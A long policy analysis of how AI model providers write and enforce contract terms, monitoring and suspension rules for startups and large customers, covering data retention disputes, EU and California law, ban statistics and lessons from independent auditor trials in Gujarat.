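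Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a federal court in northern California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic described to investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation.

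A provider that cared only about short-term income would probably have given in. The case therefore counts against the assumption behind the earlier arithmetic, at least for Anthropic and for limits it considers fundamental. But refusing also brought some benefits. Claude's app topped Apple's US download chart within days, and many AI researchers, whom Anthropic needs to recruit, supported its position.

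The dispute is still an imperfect guide to how Anthropic treats startups, or even large companies. It was about what the contract would allow, so Anthropic did not have to find a hidden breach and punish it. Anthropic's leaders also made the decision while the industry watched, whereas hardly anyone would know if staff dropped a complaint about a hiring app.

The refusal may have done little to restrict the military, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but critics questioned whether the wording would prevent those uses. If the critics are right, the refusal displaced these uses to another provider on a large scale.

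Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to make choices like these. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose. This duty allows the company to give up revenue for safety, but it doesn't require any particular level of usage policy enforcement. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a job applicant or a child harmed by a startup's product could not. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it wants investors to see it as a normal business.

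### What do large customers' private contracts change?

A large customer may not need lenient enforcement if it can negotiate different rules. The few negotiated or specialised terms that are public are mostly for government and education customers, and they include both lighter and heavier duties than the standard terms.

In June 2024 Anthropic described exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The agencies still could not use it for disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship or malicious hacking. A year later Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. These customers got more freedom than a startup has, but within limits that Anthropic had announced.

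OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon loosened some controls and added others. It permits all lawful uses, subject to the limits OpenAI described. By OpenAI's account, the models must run in the cloud, where the company controls the safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. An ordinary startup would not get such broad permission, but OpenAI employees would not oversee its work either.

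Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, schools must still follow the usage policy and regional restrictions, and must also confirm that they have authority under student privacy law to let Anthropic handle their pupils' data. These terms are a standard contract for one type of customer rather than a concession to a large one, so they provide little evidence of what a bank or a software company can negotiate.

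Much less is known about large commercial customers. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts, which shows that some of them negotiate on price, but not whether they also negotiate on safety. OpenAI has given safety as one reason for its custom contracts with large partners, so it may well ask them for more than it asks of a startup, such as regular reports or a named person who must respond to an incident, which a startup with three employees could hardly offer.

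A private contract can also be lenient without changing the list of forbidden uses. Suppose a provider can suspend a startup on standard terms the day it suspects a breach, while a large customer has negotiated 30 days to respond before any suspension. If the large customer's product gives dangerous advice to 1,000 people a day, another 30,000 people could receive it before the provider has the right to suspend service.

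## Which contract terms carry safety duties to the startup and its users?

Standard contracts make a startup responsible to its model provider for what its users do, but they rarely require the startup to test its product or to look for or report harm. The provider's main safety power is to suspend access, which helps only after it learns of a problem. Laws in the EU and California add duties that no contract can remove, though some of the EU duties will not apply until December 2027 or later.

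### Passing the rules on to users

A provider has no contract with a startup's users, so it has to apply its rules to them through the startup. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement requires the startup to promise that it "will not, and will not permit End Users to" break the usage policy. Only OpenAI can enforce that promise, and only against the startup. If the startup's own terms leave out one of the policy's rules, a user who breaks that rule may not be breaching any contract.

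The word "permit" also leaves it unclear how hard a startup must try to prevent breaches. It clearly covers a startup that knows about a breach and ignores it, but perhaps not one that never checked for breaches. Anthropic's wording is stricter because users may use the service only in compliance with the policy, regardless of how hard the startup tried to control them. Neither contract requires the startup to copy the policy into its own terms.

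OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are more explicit about one feature, Prompt-to-Voice. A customer that creates synthetic voices with it must require its users to get consent before copying anyone's voice and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. This is a proper flow-down clause, and OpenAI can read the startup's terms to check that they include these requirements.

Contracts are more likely to omit a provider's rules when a startup's customers build their own products. Suppose a startup sells voice kits to toy companies. The startup has accepted its provider's rules on children, but the toy companies have accepted only the startup's terms. If those terms only require them to obey the law, a toy company can sell a bear with no content filter without breaking any contract. The provider can suspend the startup, but that would disable the voice features of every toy built on the kit.

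A customer agreement from xAI (2025) closes part of this gap. If xAI lets a customer's users build further products, the people who use those products also count as end users, and the customer is responsible for them. The voice-kit startup would have good reason to put the rules into its contracts with toy companies.

### Information, audits and incident reports

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. This helps Anthropic once it suspects a problem, but the clause sets no deadline and does not require customers to volunteer information. OpenAI's agreement has no general clause of this kind.

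Neither company's standard terms give it the right to audit a customer's records, although OpenAI's customers can ask once a year for independent audits of OpenAI's own security. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* does reserve the right to audit companies whose products serve minors. Companies that cannot demonstrate compliance may receive warnings or, in serious or repeated cases, lose access. But the guidance doesn't list the records a company must keep, so an auditor could find little to examine.

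It is also unclear how firmly the guidance binds customers. The Services Agreement does not list it among the policies customers accept, but OpenAI's service terms require them to follow the API's documentation, which arguably includes the guidance.

The notice clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts cover account security. Customers must tell OpenAI about unauthorised access, and must tell Anthropic about a compromised account or an attack that could harm the service. Neither clause covers harm to the public. If a startup's app coaches a teenager to hide an eating disorder, and nobody has broken into the account, the notice clause does not require the startup to tell its provider.

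### Suspension and time to fix a fault

OpenAI has given itself more freedom to suspend customers. Its *Business Terms* of November 2023 allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, and OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the problem first. By May 2025, any violation was enough. OpenAI still promised reasonable efforts to give notice, but no longer promised to let the customer try to fix the problem before suspension. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of contract changes, lists the same three grounds for suspension in the version dated 1 January 2026: a legal requirement, a violation, or the need to prevent harm.

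The customer still has 30 days to fix a material breach before OpenAI can end the contract. As under Anthropic's terms, however, the customer can lose access during that time.

OpenAI's agreement also provides a narrower remedy, which lets OpenAI ask a customer to suspend a single user and suspend that user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. The startup's other users would then keep access to the product. But when people log in only to the startup's own app, OpenAI has no user account to close, so it still depends on the startup to suspend them.

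Another clause makes ending a contract cheaper for OpenAI than the earlier arithmetic implied. If a customer has committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid part becomes due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it because OpenAI breached the agreement. This applies even if OpenAI ended the contract over a safety violation, so OpenAI has less reason to be patient with the customer for the rest of that term, though it would still risk losing the renewal.

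OpenAI may also share information about abusive content after it suspends or ends a customer's access, where this is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. OpenAI could use this power to warn another provider that a dangerous product was moving to its platform, but the clause doesn't require it to warn anyone.

### Who pays for harm?

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they send or to a breach of the rules. OpenAI's customers must also cover claims related to their applications, apparently even if they broke no rule. Both indemnities give startups a reason to be careful, but they also give the provider less reason to look for dangerous products, because they reduce its expected losses from them.

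Many startups could not afford to keep this promise, so requiring them to carry insurance would help. An insurer would also probably ask how the startup had tested the product. Neither standard contract requires insurance.

OpenAI also indemnifies customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This gives a publisher a reason to keep those features on, but it does little for a toymaker, whose greatest legal risk is that a child is injured.

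OpenAI's agreement gives third parties no rights, so an injured child's family cannot sue under it. Under the contract, only OpenAI can enforce the rules meant to protect minors. If it chooses not to, parents have to rely on product liability or another law.

### When the policy or the owner changes

A startup on standard terms has to accept rule changes made during its contract or leave. Anthropic usually waits 30 days before an update takes effect, but not if a change in the law required the update. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it considers material.

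Large customers can avoid many of these changes. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a new policy generally does not apply to an order form that both companies signed before OpenAI announced the policy. A customer that signed a three-year order in September 2026 could keep the October 2025 usage policy until renewal, while a startup that ordered through the website became subject to the new policy on 20 November. The protection ends when the customer starts using a service or feature launched after it signed.

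A signed order form also overrides the usage policy if the two conflict. OpenAI can therefore change a safety rule for one customer in a document that the public never sees. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a three-year contract whose terms the companies did not disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which version of the policy applies to ServiceNow or whether the company has any exceptions.

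Neither company's standard contract gives the provider a special right to act when someone buys the customer's shares, because the customer remains the same legal entity. The new owner could dismiss everyone who reviews dangerous conversations and would not have to tell the provider. When SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because that contract allowed cancellation after a change of ownership.

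If a buyer takes over a startup's business and contracts instead of its shares, Anthropic must consent before the startup's contract with it can move to the buyer. Anthropic could use this requirement to ask for safety commitments or to obstruct a rival. OpenAI's standard agreement requires only 30 days' notice when a buyer takes over substantially the whole business, and the buyer inherits the startup's duties under the agreement.

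### What changes in a negotiated contract?

OpenAI's contract for US government buyers is one of the few negotiated contracts that can be compared with the online version. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved the negotiated contract on 30 April 2026, and the reseller Carahsoft offers it.

| Term | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government |
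|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for breaking the usage policy | On reasonable belief | For any violation | Only if the law requires it or there is a risk of harm or liability, under the main text |
| Customer covers claims against the provider | For its data and breaches | Also for its applications | No |
| Changes to the rules | 30 days after posting | Usually 30 days' notice if material | Material changes to the agreement need both signatures |
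| Transfer to a buyer of the customer's business | Provider's consent | 30 days' notice | No clause allowing it |
| Duty to report abuse by users | None | None | Yes, for API customers in the accredited environment |

The government has much more protection against losing access. If it disputes an alleged breach, OpenAI must keep providing the service until the dispute is over. The contract is inconsistent about suspension, because an addendum still mentions suspending a customer for breaking OpenAI's policies. But even the main text allows suspension for any use that could create a credible risk of harm.

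In return, the government accepts duties that a startup on standard terms does not have. These apply when an agency builds on the API in an environment accredited under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. The agency must run moderation software and notify OpenAI if it detects "notable spikes on high severity abuse". Chat applications must stick to a topic or draw on trusted documents. If people outside the agency use an application to generate code, the agency must monitor the application for misuse.

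OpenAI attributes the lighter terms on liability and suspension to procurement law, so they aren't evidence that it favours customers who spend more. But the addendum shows that a reporting duty is practical to write, and OpenAI could add a similar sentence to its contracts with startups.

Schools get less protection than ordinary businesses. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* let Anthropic end access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse. Only a school's employees count as permitted users, so these terms don't help a startup that wants to offer Claude to children.

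### How does a cloud company in the middle change things?

A startup that buys a model through a cloud company must still follow the model maker's usage policy, but the maker may see far less of what the startup does. Under its March 2024 terms for selling Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received usage data, such as each customer's request volume, to monitor compliance, but no customer content.

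Request volume is a poor guide to safety. A talking toy and a homework helper might each send 50,000 requests a day, even if the toy were discussing knives. Google was better placed to check what the toy said, while the startup knew who was using it. A breach could therefore go unnoticed if Anthropic left content checks to Google, Google treated Anthropic's policy as Anthropic's responsibility, and the startup waited for one of them to complain. Anthropic could still ask the startup for information under the 2024 terms, but it would first need a reason to do so.

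Resale can also give a document that OpenAI hasn't signed priority over its usage policy. Under OpenAI's agreement, the order form outranks the usage policy, and in a resale the customer and the reseller sign that form. A carelessly drafted form could therefore weaken a safety rule. OpenAI's contract with the reseller may well prevent this, but such contracts are rarely public.

In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models. The policy does not list the conditions OpenAI attaches to approval. Approval is a good time to settle who will read complaints, who can block a user and how quickly each company must notify the others.

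### Duties that the law fixes

The EU AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build products on those models. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and include its acceptable use policy. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but makers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine model makers since August 2026. Model makers owe this duty to the business that builds the product, so it should still apply when that business buys access through a cloud company.

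The model's maker gives that information to the startup, and the rule doesn't require the startup to report harm back. But the Act also requires makers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, which gives those makers a reason to write incident reporting into their contracts.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include most software that ranks job applicants. A startup that builds such software on a rented model is responsible for the finished system as its maker. Another company takes on the maker's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or turns a general chatbot into one. The chatbot's original maker must then provide information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A provider can therefore avoid some work by broadly prohibiting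 such use.

Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system, including models, must also agree in writing with its maker on the information and technical help they will provide. The hiring startup and its model provider therefore need a clause that most standard contracts lack. These high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

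Adapting a model does not usually make a startup responsible for the model itself. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company generally becomes a model maker only if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, which few startups could afford.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which will normally be the startup. The company must have a published protocol for handling suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, it must also report yearly to the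 state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation of this law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that OpenAI's contract denies families. But the law's sexual content rule for minors is narrow. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a child to engage in sexual conduct. A toy that only described a sexual practice might comply with that rule while clearly breaking OpenAI's policy.

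### A contract for a children's product

A hypothetical startup making a talking night-light for children aged five to eight would face different rules depending on its model provider. Google bars apps that under-18s are likely to use, even if the developer aims them at adults. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* allowed products for minors if their makers added safety features and disclosed the use of AI. Anthropic's guidelines for such companies suggest measures like age verification.

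OpenAI's guidance for under-18s comes closest to a full set of duties. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep content suitable for children, which may include filters, monitoring and a way to escalate dangerous conversations. They must also set up zero data retention before processing personal data from children under 13, so OpenAI may have no conversations to examine after a complaint. But the guidance doesn't require a specific test before launch, set a deadline for reporting harm or set conditions for restoring access. OpenAI also published no such conditions when it suspended FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear.

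The night-light's contract could fill those gaps with five clauses:

1. Before launch, and after any change of model or instructions, the startup runs 300 simulated hour-long conversations covering sex, self-harm and dangerous objects. An independent reviewer reads them and sends the results to the provider.
2. If the startup learns of a sexual or self-harm conversation with a child, it tells the provider within 24 hours. It reports less serious failures within seven days.
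3. The startup switches off the affected feature within a day and has a week to fix and retest it. If it misses the deadline, the provider suspends the night-light's access but leaves the startup's other products alone. The provider can suspend access at once if children are in immediate danger, and can end the contract if the startup hides a failure.
4. Access returns when the night-light passes the original test again.
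5. Any company that licenses the night-light accepts the same duties, and a new owner confirms them in writing before the sale closes.

The number of tests determines how much a clean result proves. If 300 independent conversations produce no failures, the startup can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But if 5,000 night-lights each have one long conversation a week, a 1% rate would mean 50 bad conversations a week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations. Another AI model can play the child cheaply, but it may miss questions a real six-year-old would ask. Testing before launch therefore cannot replace the duty to report.

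Suppose a parent complains that the night-light explained how to light a match. Under this contract, open-ended conversation would be off by the next day, while the recorded bedtime stories kept playing, and the provider would know about the complaint within a week. Under a standard contract, the startup could ignore the problem or fix it without telling the provider. The provider might first learn of it from a newspaper, and would then have good reason to suspend the whole account.

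As with standard contracts, the provider can choose not to enforce these clauses. The startup can also escape them by switching providers. Retailers could reduce this second problem by requiring the same test before they sell the night-light, since the test would then apply whichever model the product used.

### Would these duties favour large companies?

A fixed duty costs a small company more in proportion to its sales. If reviewing each simulated conversation takes 15 minutes, 300 of them take 75 hours. At $60 an hour, plus $500 for the model, each round of tests costs $5,000. Four rounds a year would cost $20,000, or $4 for each of the 5,000 night-lights. That expense would be negligible for a large toy company, but a startup that sold only 200 night-lights would have to recover $100 on each one, which could easily put it out of business.

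Exempting small companies from child safety rules is a bad idea, since their products can hurt a child just as badly. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* applies its rules against child sexual abuse "regardless of your platform's size or use case". But the same rule against abuse can apply to every company without requiring identical paperwork from each. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets small companies use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems and caps their fines at a lower level.

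Providers can also write safety rules that many developers can reuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes rules that developers can use to protect teenagers from six kinds of risk, including graphic sexual content and dangerous challenges. OpenAI calls them a starting point rather than a guarantee. A night-light for six-year-olds that uses a model would need stricter rules. Still, a startup without a safety team saves money if it can adapt tested rules rather than write its own.

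The test could grow with the product. A startup might run 30 conversations before a trial with 50 families, and the full 300 before selling thousands of night-lights. Thirty clean conversations only rule out a failure rate above about 10%, so each child in the trial could face a much higher risk than a later customer. But if each family has one long conversation a week, the trial would produce at most about five bad conversations a week, compared with 50 for the full launch at a 1% failure rate. The startup should tell trial families about the higher risk before they agree, and the duty to report within 24 hours should apply from the first night.

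Large companies gain a more worrying advantage if they can negotiate these duties away. A startup on standard terms would then pay for tests that a competitor with a private order form could skip. Providers could prevent this by making the clauses on children take priority over every order form.

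## Which monitoring arrangements hold up when enforcement costs money?

When monitoring threatens sales, it is most likely to continue if the law requires it or if someone outside the sale chooses and pays the monitor. In June 2026 Anthropic required businesses using its strongest public model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days to check for misuse. Customers objected, and within three months Anthropic had agreed to let them hold the data themselves. The best evidence on protecting monitors from commercial pressure comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India, although startups can change models more easily than factories can move.

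### How does a provider find a breach?

Most detection starts with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to break a rule. Anthropic runs them on its models' inputs and outputs, and its newest system also examines the model's internal activity. A high score can block the answer or alert staff to the account.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 950 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 365 hours to check them all.

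Known images of child sexual abuse are easier to find. Hash matching turns each uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. In the first half of 2026, hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports (84%) that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It wouldn't work on a talking toy's answers, because their wording changes each time.

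A provider needs to tell a startup's users apart to find out who is responsible for a breach. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both let a startup attach a code to each request that identifies a user without naming them. If a hiring startup sends 100,000 requests a day and 90 of them break a rule, the violations are easy to miss in the account's totals. But if all 90 carry the code of a recruiter who sent only 100 requests, the problem is obvious, and the startup can block that recruiter.

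Anthropic's investigators also look for patterns across accounts and compare them with outside information about known attackers. They get other leads from user reports, public forums and a contractor that searches public sources for signs of abuse. But people who use a startup's product may not know whose model it runs on, so they will probably take any complaints to the startup.

### Where providers lose sight of users

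Without user codes, a provider sees only a startup's pooled traffic. According to a March 2025 help page from Anthropic, its warnings to API customers depended on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". The effect depends on how Anthropic set the thresholds, which the page does not explain. If the threshold is a percentage, one abusive user can go unnoticed among thousands of honest ones. If it is a number of breaches, a large startup will cross it sooner than a small one with worse users.

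Under zero data retention, a provider can still run classifiers while it processes a request, but it can't read the conversation afterward. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. These checks may catch a toy whose conversation turns sexual after an hour, because a startup's server normally sends the earlier part of the conversation with each new message. They are less likely to catch someone who spreads an attack over several sessions or accounts.

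Zero retention also makes false alarms harder to resolve. In the example above, the provider would have about 11,000 flags and no text to check them against. It could punish customers on weak evidence or wait for a pattern strong enough to act on without checking the text. It has more financial reason to wait when the customer is valuable.

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged for it and has people review them. Customers cannot negotiate this away, even if they have zero data retention.

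The model's maker sees even less when a startup buys access through a cloud provider. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that for every earlier Claude model on Amazon's Bedrock service, customers' prompts and answers stayed inside Amazon's cloud. Anthropic notes that its partners run their own screening for child sexual abuse material. But Amazon and Google can each see only what a startup sends through their own cloud. If the startup splits its traffic between them or also uses Anthropic directly, even for innocent reasons, no single company sees all of it.

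### What do 11.4 million bans show?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 690,000 a year earlier, according to Anthropic's 2025 figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

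Anthropic reversed about one in 270 bans in the first half of 2026. That rate doesn't show how many bans were mistakes, because most banned users never appealed. If all the bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban, but some honest users probably didn't appeal either.

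The share of successful appeals more than tripled in a year. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The figures also don't match appeals to the bans they concern, so some 2026 appeals may be about accounts banned in 2025.

Like the total for late 2025, these figures combine companies with chat users and count all kinds of breach together, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about business customers. If Anthropic had banned 20,000 startups in those six months, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the total. The roughly 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year could all have lost access without visibly changing the total.

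The totals also leave out milder treatment, such as giving a large customer a warning and two months to fix its product. A provider could therefore report millions of bans while handling violations by every important customer informally.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially against hacking and biological threats. Anthropic required businesses using either one to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this requirement allowed no opt-out and overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated.

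Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company wanted to compare requests because an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and because espionage and extortion campaigns may be recognisable only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

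At launch, the rule also covered access resold through cloud providers. According to InfoQ, Bedrock customers could use Fable only if they agreed to send their data to Anthropic, where people might review it. AWS blocked requests to the new models from accounts set to zero retention. Companies that build on Claude had to pass the rule on to their own customers. In Cursor's forum, a reply to *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* explained that an administrator had to opt in before a team could use Fable, and that customers could not avoid the rule by using their own API key.

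But the rule covered only the new models. A business could turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, where it could still use older versions of Claude.

Customers reacted almost immediately. On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers examined the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, and Microsoft was concerned that a rival would see its confidential information during an investigation. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare companies and law firms had similar difficulties, and that privacy rules prevented some of them from adopting the models.

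On 19 August, OpenAI used the dispute to its advantage by previewing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's preview may have led Anthropic to move faster, but Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, so it had probably started work on the change before the preview.

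Under the new system, Anthropic's software still analyses a customer's recent traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the software sends any warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and that no Anthropic employee has to review the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on 24 November that the system had entered public beta.

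Anthropic kept the ability to compare requests, which was its main safety argument for the rule, and gave up custody of the data and routine human review. This is a sensible exchange for a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch them too. It would work much less well for a startup whose own product breaks the rules. A toymaker warned about its own toy could fix it or ignore the warning. Anthropic's system also focuses on hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so it might not produce that warning at all.

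OpenAI's design gives the provider a little more information than Anthropic's announcement promises Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a suspected breach and can use them to decide whether to act, while the customer sees the full alert. An innocent customer can clear its name by sending OpenAI the conversation. A customer that refuses looks suspicious, but a law firm might refuse only because the conversation is confidential. OpenAI therefore still may not know enough to suspend a major client with confidence.

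Anthropic made its clearest concession to sales while the new system was unfinished. It had argued that it could not detect some attacks without storing data, but from early September it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary option mainly to customers' internal applications, though certain products built on Claude can offer it to their own eligible business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Real-time classifiers kept running, and Anthropic could withdraw the option after misuse. Those limits probably kept the risk low, but Anthropic accepted for nearly three months a monitoring gap that it had considered unacceptable in June.

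Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, so the company considered it important enough to tell investors about. The episode is fairly good evidence that customers can change how a provider monitors them. It is weaker evidence that revenue was the only reason for the change, because hospitals and banks had legal duties to protect the data.

### Who should choose and pay the monitor?

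The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

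The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the reformed system and left the rest as they were. In the reformed group, auditors could not choose their clients and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be very unlikely if they were honest. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move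 a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

This is strong evidence because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But the random assignments, central payments and repeat measurements were all introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

A startup that hires its own safety tester has the same hold over the tester that a factory had over its auditor under the old arrangement in Gujarat. A model provider that polices a paying startup is in a similar position to the auditor, but it has more to lose, because enforcing its policies means giving up all of the customer's future business rather than one audit fee.

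The reform could apply fairly directly to product tests. Providers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign testers to talking toys, companion chatbots or hiring tools. A second tester would repeat a fifth of the conversations. Testing 1,000 products at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, or 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Startups are less certain to respond as the factories did. The regulator in Gujarat received the reports and could close factories down. A startup whose test results went only to its provider might face no consequence if the provider wanted to keep its business, and it could switch models if the provider did act. The safety of a conversation is also harder to measure than pollution from a chimney, which different engineers can check with the same probe. Two reviewers may disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot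 encouraged an eating disorder.

A similar problem arises when outsiders inspect a provider. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Evaluators with this access could, in principle, read enforcement files and check whether large customers got extra time. But METR mainly studies dangers from the models themselves, so an audit of enforcement would need its own mandate. Anthropic also decided whom to let in.

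### Can a provider protect enforcement from its own sales staff?

The simplest protection is to keep sales staff out of the decision. The people who decide whether to suspend a startup would not see how much it pays, and sales staff could defend a customer only in writing.

US rules for credit rating agencies work in much the same way. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, so the rules bar anyone involved in sales from helping to determine a rating. The rules don't always work. In 2022 the rating agency S&P agreed to pay $20 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that its commercial staff had pressured analysts over the rating of a mortgage bond. But because the pressure itself was a violation, the regulator did not have to prove that the rating was wrong.

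Separating reviewers from revenue concerns slows decisions and can hide facts they need. Cutting off a hospital's software could hurt patients, so a reviewer should know who depends on a product even without knowing what it earns. The separation also fails if senior managers control the reviewers' budget or limit their powers. Meta's cap on revenue lost to enforcement came from managers, so moving the reviewers to another department would not have removed it.

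Fixed penalties leave less room for favouritism when a provider punishes a breach. YouTube, for example, removes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. A model provider could publish a deadline for each type of breach, such as one day to switch off a feature that endangers children. Some penalties would then not suit the case, and the provider might treat a careless founder like a dishonest one.

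Favouritism can also move to an earlier stage, when someone decides whether a breach counts. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Meta's cross-check programme gave millions of prominent users extra review before ordinary penalties applied. Some judgement is worth keeping, though. In another Gujarat experiment, run alongside the audit trial, Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of factory inspections and made the extra ones random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the factories complied only slightly more, and that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. A reasonable compromise would be to let reviewers choose where to look but require written reasons whenever they soften a penalty.

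Publishing enforcement results by customer size would make favouritism easier to see. Providers already produce standardised reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows regulatory templates, but it covers certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service, rather than startups on the API. Adding customer size would cost little, since the provider knows what each account pays. The results could reveal confidential information if only two or three very large customers had committed a certain type of breach, so the provider might have to combine several types or years.

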